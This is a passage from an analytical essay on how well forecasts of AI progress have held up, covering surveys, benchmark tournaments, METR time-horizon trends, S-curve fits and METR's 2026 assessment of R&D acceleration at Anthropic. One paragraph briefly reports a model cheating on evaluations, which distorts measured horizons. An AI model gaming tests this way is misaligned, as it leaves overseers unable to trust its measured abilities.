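The predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Forecasters most often chose a date about twenty years ahead, and 34 of the 95 put it between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. The dates of 15 forecasts had already passed without human-level AI, and these forecasts had also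 tended to look about twenty years ahead. The 15 failures are limited evidence of poor forecasting, because until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed.

The study's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from other people's, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded what kind of argument each prediction relied on, but they had read it as showing whether the forecaster was an expert. They accepted the correction, which doesn't affect the spread of the dates or the 15 failures.

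Almost all the forecasts relied on judgement. Armstrong and Sotala expected them to be poor because people get better at predicting when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI in 2040 has to wait decades to find out. Forecasts of next year's test scores avoid this problem because they can be checked so soon.

### Researchers' judgement in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Few of these had a measured series to extend, so the answers are mostly judgement. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023 and counted six that were too early and six too late. The researchers had picked the right year for the essay. Rethink Priorities was less impressed after separately scoring the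 survey's probabilities and getting a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. Within three months, ChatGPT reached five that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents also expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

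Alexander suspects that respondents were picking a number of years that sounded reasonable. Researchers who always say that a moderately hard problem is five to ten years away will look accurate in one survey but not in the next. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved back by three years. The researchers' 2016 forecasts for human-level AI were even less stable. The median was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when she asked the same about every occupation.

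### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He asked what the best AI score on each of four tests would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The tests included MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions).

*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 68%. They had considered both outcomes extremely unlikely. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video test and slightly overestimated it on a test of image recognition on deliberately altered pictures.

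The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have been wrong about the following years. They had predicted slightly over 50% for June 2025. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the result of Barnett's (2021) question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50% by 2026.

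MATH was only months old and had no history of scores, so it's hard to call this a failure of trend extrapolation. The only available trend was in the paper that introduced the test, where accuracy rose very slowly with model size. Extending that trend would have given an even lower forecast. Such a trend is only useful while developers keep making models in the same way, and Google had trained Minerva on a large amount of mathematical text.

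In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both near the middle of his ranges. He had used the overall trend, and for MATH he had also listed specific ways to raise the score and estimated the gain from each. He guessed that more training on mathematics might add about 5 points, and that better prompting for step-by-step reasoning might add 3 to 5. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he checked this reasoning and found that he had identified most of the sources of the gain. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more text, and that a new top-scoring model could be worse than the previous one in some respects.

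A year of feedback may have helped Steinhardt, but the true MMLU score in 2023 was again far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters thought likely. Their median forecast was 72.5%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus about level with himself and Hypermind last.

### Tournaments with wider questions

Forecasters have overestimated some aspects of AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts on the 69 questions that had been settled, out of 111 commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The forecasts showed no overall bias because the errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of new papers in parts of machine learning.

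The hardware result suggests that a good data series isn't enough to produce a good forecast. Some of those questions concerned the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which researchers have tracked since 1993. But Prieto's data don't show how the forecasters arrived at their numbers, so they may have extended the series badly or not extended it at all. Overall, the tournament forecasts did only a little better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's scale, where spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores 0, compared with an average of 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

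A tournament held in 2022 allows a more direct comparison between judgement and extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 settled questions about AI, climate technology and weapons. The 169 participants were experts in these fields and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute compared their forecasts with two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either formula. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

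That is good evidence for extrapolating in general, but weaker evidence for extrapolating AI progress. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, where a formula is hard to beat. The participants' errors also differed by subject. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. They gave 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. On climate technology, the participants were too optimistic. The domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, sixty times the real amount.

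The participants' worst AI forecast may have been about training costs. Planned Obsolescence, a blog, noted in 2023 that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. The blog predicted that a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, which was too high by Epoch's estimate but much closer.

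### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of the year. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives some results from a review by Epoch AI. The starting scores for the first three tests include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or answered.

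| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
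| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores are much better than those of 2021. Some respondents explained their answers, which helps show where extrapolation would have helped. Epoch thinks they underestimated Cybench partly because they reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. On revenue, many did extend the trend, but they assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure they were given was out of date, but correcting it would not have been enough, since tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

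Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores partly because benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch was puzzled that the scores stopped near 81% and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to limit a system to about 84% unless it had memorised the expected answers. The forecasters may therefore have been roughly right about the models' abilities but failed to account for the benchmark's faults.

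Another panel did badly over an even shorter period. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The experts seem to have been off by five years, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, compared with a forecast of about two for 2026, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

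### METR's line after a year

METR's time horizons allow a test of pure extrapolation, with no panel adjusting the answer. In March 2025 METR had a doubling time of about seven months, or 207 days in a slightly more exact version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, by which time the line had reached

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

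METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The old trend line reaches 12 hours in March 2027, so the model came 13 months early. Its 95% interval, from 5 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the forecast. But the starting value of the line is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was at the top of its own interval, 106 minutes, the forecast rises to 5.6 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

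METR also replaced part of its test suite in January 2026, but this doesn't explain the error. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the line gives 2.3 hours on the original suite, where METR measured 4.8, and 2.5 hours on the revised suite, where METR measured 5.3. After nine months, the line was too low by a factor of about two on both suites, although its value on the original suite was still within the wide interval.

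An error of this size was to be expected. By Farmer and Lafond's rule, the typical error for a trend this fast is a factor of 2.9 after one year, and METR's line was off by a factor of 3.75. Farmer and Lafond also found that longer records give better forecasts, but in this case the doubling time from the full record was the one that failed.

People who could adjust the trend by judgement were also too cautious. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey that Epoch reviewed, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. By early March her forecast already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar result for the 80% horizon. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median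 expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes according to the institute (others give about 4 hours).

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what the old seven-month doubling time gives from a start of 1.5 hours, whereas a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their judgement did not correct the old trend, even though evidence of faster growth had been public since January.

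### The pace of AI 2027

Over almost the same period, the scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later estimate was about 75%. In the scenario, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 42 months, until autumn 2028, and at 75% it would happen in spring 2028. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario.

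The average combines very different items. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that AI company revenue was running ahead of the scenario. Coding uplift scored very low, mainly because AI Futures Project had revised its estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR study suggested that AI tools were helping programmers much less than people thought, so the project lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. Nobody had measured uplift well at either date, so the grade for this item compares one judgement with another. One commenter suspected that the estimates of uplift were too low, but added that they were very uncertain.

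*AI 2027* did not extrapolate METR's line. A forecaster who averaged the two might have done better than either in 2025, but could not have known beforehand that the outcome would fall between them. There is also no simple correction to apply now. Predicting slightly faster change in every forecast would have improved those for MATH and METR's horizons, but worsened those for computing hardware, public concern and the events in *AI 2027*.

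### Good short-run forecasts and dates for AGI

Almost all of these forecasts looked one to three years ahead, and most were about test scores. Simon and Minsky's failed forecasts looked further ahead and made a different kind of claim, that machines would do any work a person can do. No trend-based forecast of AGI from the 2020s has been scored yet, and the older ones by Moravec and Kurzweil aren't due either.

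So far, short-run accuracy hasn't helped identify whose long-run forecasts to trust, though it still might. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. A good explanation from Epoch AI is that two people can agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades off, differ in roughly this way. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not settle their disagreement. Naam's finding that horizons are far shorter on companies' own work than on METR's tasks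 is more relevant to it.

The panel that underestimated METR's time horizons expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The panel's underestimates of progress on tests don't by themselves justify moving that date earlier, because its definition of AGI demands much more than passing tests. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and the panel has no record of forecasting anything like that.

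Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" will be among the first of the new forecasts to reach its date. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions at the halfway point, with three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one, that openly released models would fade, doesn't depend on any of his trend curves. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which should make it harder to change the criteria when 2027 ends.

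## What would show that a trend is ending

A forecaster who extends a curve can also list in advance what evidence would count against the forecast. Choosing that evidence is difficult because a quantity that will soon level off grows almost exactly like one that won't, and AI measurements are noisy enough to hide a change for months. The list should include signs of a speed-up as well as a slowdown, because either would make the forecast wrong.

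### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The usual formula for an S-curve is

*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the inflection point. Long before *t*₀, the second term in the denominator is so large that the 1 makes no difference, and *h* grows exponentially. The table compares such an S-curve with an exponential that starts out identical to it, for an early doubling time of seven months.

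| Months before inflection | Exponential (share of ceiling) | S-curve (share of ceiling) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 23 | 10% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 14 | 25% | 20% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 50% | 33% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 |

Two years before the inflection point, the curves differ by less than 10%. At the inflection point, they are one doubling apart. METR's original 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from half to twice its estimate, so that gap is about as large as the margin of error for a single model. The forecaster also doesn't know the true early growth rate, and an exponential with a slightly longer doubling time would hide part of the gap.

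Growth in hours per month is fastest at the inflection point, so a chart in hours looks most impressive just as the curve starts to flatten. By then the doubling time is already twice its initial value.

### The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tested whether METR's data rule out an S-curve. They used the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR's own S-curve had its inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

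Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4 at half its measured 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 at 10% below its measured 138 minutes. The squared errors are about 7 and 190, so the small miss on GPT-5 counts 26 times as much as the large one on GPT-4. If the errors are measured in logarithms, the miss on GPT-4 counts about 40 times as much as the one on GPT-5.

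Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2024 and 2025. A similar curve fitted to those models' readings doubles about every three months at first. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, which is about 15 times too short, although the difference is only five minutes.

Logarithms seem the better choice here because METR's margins of error grow in proportion to the horizon. The S-curve's typical error, measured in minutes, was about 5, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR's interval for GPT-5 was 213 minutes wide, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of most readings is partly matching noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to METR's curve, which was fitted to minimise a different error, and that they tested their own curves only on the data used to fit them.

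An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling a reading from around that date gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives about 1.7 hours for 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit and exceeded that ceiling, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder. Its interval was wide enough to include lower values. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 12 hours, 3.5 times the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview with at least 16 hours, nearly five times. METR had revised its tasks by then, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about 5 hours.

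### Separating base ability from reasoning

In their second model, Ge and colleagues split a system's ability into base ability *b* and reasoning ability *r*:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

Both *b* and *r* follow S-curves over time, *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are fitted constants, and *r* is zero for models without reasoning training. The formula multiplies the base and reasoning terms because reasoning achieves little without a good base model and greatly improves a good one. A product of several evenly spaced S-curves provably grows exponentially until the first inflection point, slows as each curve levels off, and stops growing after the last one does.

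The fit put the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. The second date lay beyond the data, and at most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training. Replacing the S-curves with exponentials raised the typical error from 14 minutes to 54, but this is weaker evidence for S-curves than it seems. The exponential version includes METR's simple curve as a special case, so it should have been able to match that curve's error of 18 minutes. It failed to do so because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on tasks and then scored them in minutes.

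The projection from this model stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's seven-month line reaches about 5 hours by that date, so Opus 4.6 had already passed both projections in February.

Separating base ability from reasoning ability may still be useful. Epoch AI made a similar split and found that two separate straight trends predicted best on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Progress levels off if each ability follows an S-curve and continues if each follows a straight line, but the data up to 2025 didn't show which was right. Base ability may not have levelled off for good, since OpenAI's perplexity series improved steeply in 2026 after a long flat stretch.

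Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The later measurements therefore count against their fitted ceiling but not against their main argument, that two curves with very different futures can fit the same 15 points. Their own fit illustrates the problem, because an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate before growth has clearly slowed. They left it to people who know the research to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

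### How long a slowdown would stay hidden

Suppose METR gives a model a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, somewhat narrower than the one for Opus 4.6. Its ends are log₂(55/8.5) ≈ 2.7 doublings apart. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.7 doublings.

If the doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, then after *t* months the horizon is *t*/4 − *t*/8 = *t*/8 doublings below the old line. It is two standard errors below the line, or about 1.4 doublings, after

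*t* = 8 × 1.37 ≈ 11 months

If growth stops completely, this takes 4 × 1.37 ≈ 5.5 months. The table gives the same calculation for other margins of error.

| Measurement | Standard error (doublings) | Doubling time goes from 4 to 8 months | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four independent readings | 0.34 | 5.5 months | 2.7 months |
| One reading, interval of 8.5 to 55 hours | 0.69 | 11 months | 5.5 months |
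| One reading, interval of 5 to 66 hours | 0.95 | 15 months | 7.6 months |

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the old line exactly, that growth changes all at once, that METR measures a leading model at the right moment, and that errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. Averaging several models helps less than the first row suggests, because the models share some errors when they attempt the same tasks and METR uses the same human times for all of them.

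Even then, the forecaster would have only a one-in-two chance of seeing the slowdown on time, because half of all readings would land above the two-standard-error mark by luck. For a chance of about five in six, the forecaster has to wait until the expected gap is three standard errors, which takes 16 months for the slowdown and 8 for the stop. If the trend hasn't changed, about one reading in 44 still falls at least two standard errors below the line, so a forecaster who checks ten models a year has a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

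The old trend line is also uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 goes up to 161 days, or 5.3 months. If the true figure is that high, a forecaster who assumed four months would see a shortfall of 0.7 doublings after 11 months without any slowdown. Farmer and Lafond's rule gives a typical error of 1.5 doublings after one year for a trend this fast, so a shortfall of 1.4 could be an ordinary setback after which growth continues at its old rate. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but not proof that the trend has ended.

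The ECI would show a change sooner. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro was six points wide, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. If growth fell from 14 points a year to seven, the best score would be two standard errors below the trend line after about six months. If growth stopped, this would take about three months.

### Saturated tests, missing results and pauses

A real slowdown should appear in several series, including records of work inside companies and tests on which models still score badly. It might appear first in inputs such as chip sales or data centre construction. For example, the efficiency of American power stations stopped rising eight years before electricity use left its trend.

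A saturated test, as METR's suite was becoming by early 2026, can produce a flat series while models keep improving. Success rates on the longest tasks help show whether this is happening. If models still fail most of those tasks and aren't getting better, their ability has probably stalled. If they complete nearly all of them, METR needs longer tasks.

Cheating can also distort a measured time horizon, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes that test prompts can affect how often a model cheats. A low horizon might reflect a decision to count cheating runs as failures.

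Sometimes a series looks flat because nobody has published new results. METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026 and released an updated chart on 20 November, with few new horizons in between. In September it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 by a different method, with ten working days of access and five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). The gap in the chart lasted more than six months, longer than the 5.5 months it would take to detect a complete stop from one reading.

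Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because of safety incidents. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to slow its improvement of models. If all leading developers stopped work for three months and then resumed at the old pace, horizons would stay 0.75 doublings below the old line, about one standard error. If the slowdown lasted, the gap would keep growing.

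If a company only delays releases and continues its research, the public series falls behind and later catches up. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That suggests the pauses did not hold development back for long, though one release can't show how far OpenAI would have got without them.

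### A speed-up is also a change of trend

METR's trend line, which had time horizons doubling every seven months, was too low by a factor of almost four within a year because horizons had started to grow faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three paths: doublings every seven months, doublings every 3.5 months, and a return from the faster pace to the slower one by the end of 2026. With a standard error of 0.7 doublings, the first two paths take almost ten months to move two standard errors apart.

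After Mythos came out, the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, asked whether it marked another speed-up. By Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as the AECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. Todd considered four explanations:

- the result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals;
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring progress forward without raising the later pace;
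- models had learned general skills for long tasks, so their horizons would grow faster and faster;
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. To find out, he proposed watching Mythos's 80% horizon, the ECI scores of the next major models, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of uplift, and the price of computing.

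He expected the 80% horizon to be about six hours. METR measured between three and four, which was still more than twice the previous best of 1.5 hours. The ECI results were also mixed. No model set a new record for some time after Claude Fable 5, but then one scored above the trend.

The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If they continue at 10-fold and 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold a year when Anthropic has 20% of it and about 8-fold when Anthropic has 70%. The acceleration could therefore come entirely from Anthropic's rising share, and would end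 once Anthropic made up nearly all of the total.

Uplift was harder to judge. Anthropic researchers had put their own productivity gain at a median of twofold in February, and at fourfold with Mythos. Todd gave more weight to a 1.6-fold estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because research also needs compute, he thought a gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain Mythos.

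The price of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but then it began to rise. One forecaster would expect this if AI workers were becoming more valuable faster than companies could buy chips. But a few popular coding products could also have raised prices, so a short rise is weak evidence about research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published much better evidence on uplift in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time positions, and they held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took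 no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

Anthropic's scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks had become twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast is plausible.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison period and on which models METR includes. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier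 rate was about a third higher, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

Epoch AI's public index shows no similar break in October 2025. Todd had suggested that such differences arise because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. The measured trend also depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders who rely on public scores may therefore notice a change several months late.

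The AECI also covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade. It could therefore rise twice as fast even if work such as choosing a new research direction did not speed up at all. Newsroom America notes that success in such work is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR also gave reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

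The causes are less certain than the speed-up itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, which weakens Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run. But it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

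Spending could still be a cause even if training compute is ruled out. A company can also buy more experiments, more data and more use of its own models as research assistants. A speed-up bought that way lasts only as long as budgets keep growing, whereas one that comes from better AI could sustain itself. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that share includes help from AI regardless of how much Anthropic spent on it, so it doesn't show whether the speed-up came from growing budgets or better AI.

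Readers can't check most of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions match his own.

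Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

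METR's result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. A clear slowdown at Anthropic before November 2027, without a pause, would count against METR's assessment.

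### Tests for the next year

The table's thresholds for METR's horizons and the ECI are two standard errors from the current trend. The other thresholds are judgements, because nobody publishes margins of error for those series. OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to about 5.8 hours in May 2027 at its recent pace, or to about 3.6 hours at half that pace. Company revenue that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

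| Series | Result that would suggest a change | Waiting time | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, slowing | below 40% of the value on a four-month line | 11 months if the doubling time doubles, 5.5 if growth stops | saturated tasks, treatment of cheating, a line that was too steep |
| METR's 50% horizon, speeding up | above 2.6 times the value on that line | 5.5 months if the doubling time halves | new tasks, one unusually large training run |
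| Best ECI score, slowing | 3.6 points below a line rising 14 points a year | 6 months if growth halves, 3 if it stops | delayed releases, a deliberate pause, saturated tests |
| Best ECI score, speeding up | 3.6 points above that line | 3 months if growth doubles | release of models that a company had held back |
| OpenAI's in-house 50% horizon | below 4 hours in May 2027 | 7 months from October 2026 | researchers giving agents harder work |
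| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | less than doubles in six months | 6 months | price cuts, competition, too few chips to serve customers |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | less than doubles in a year | 12 months | construction delays, more efficient chips |
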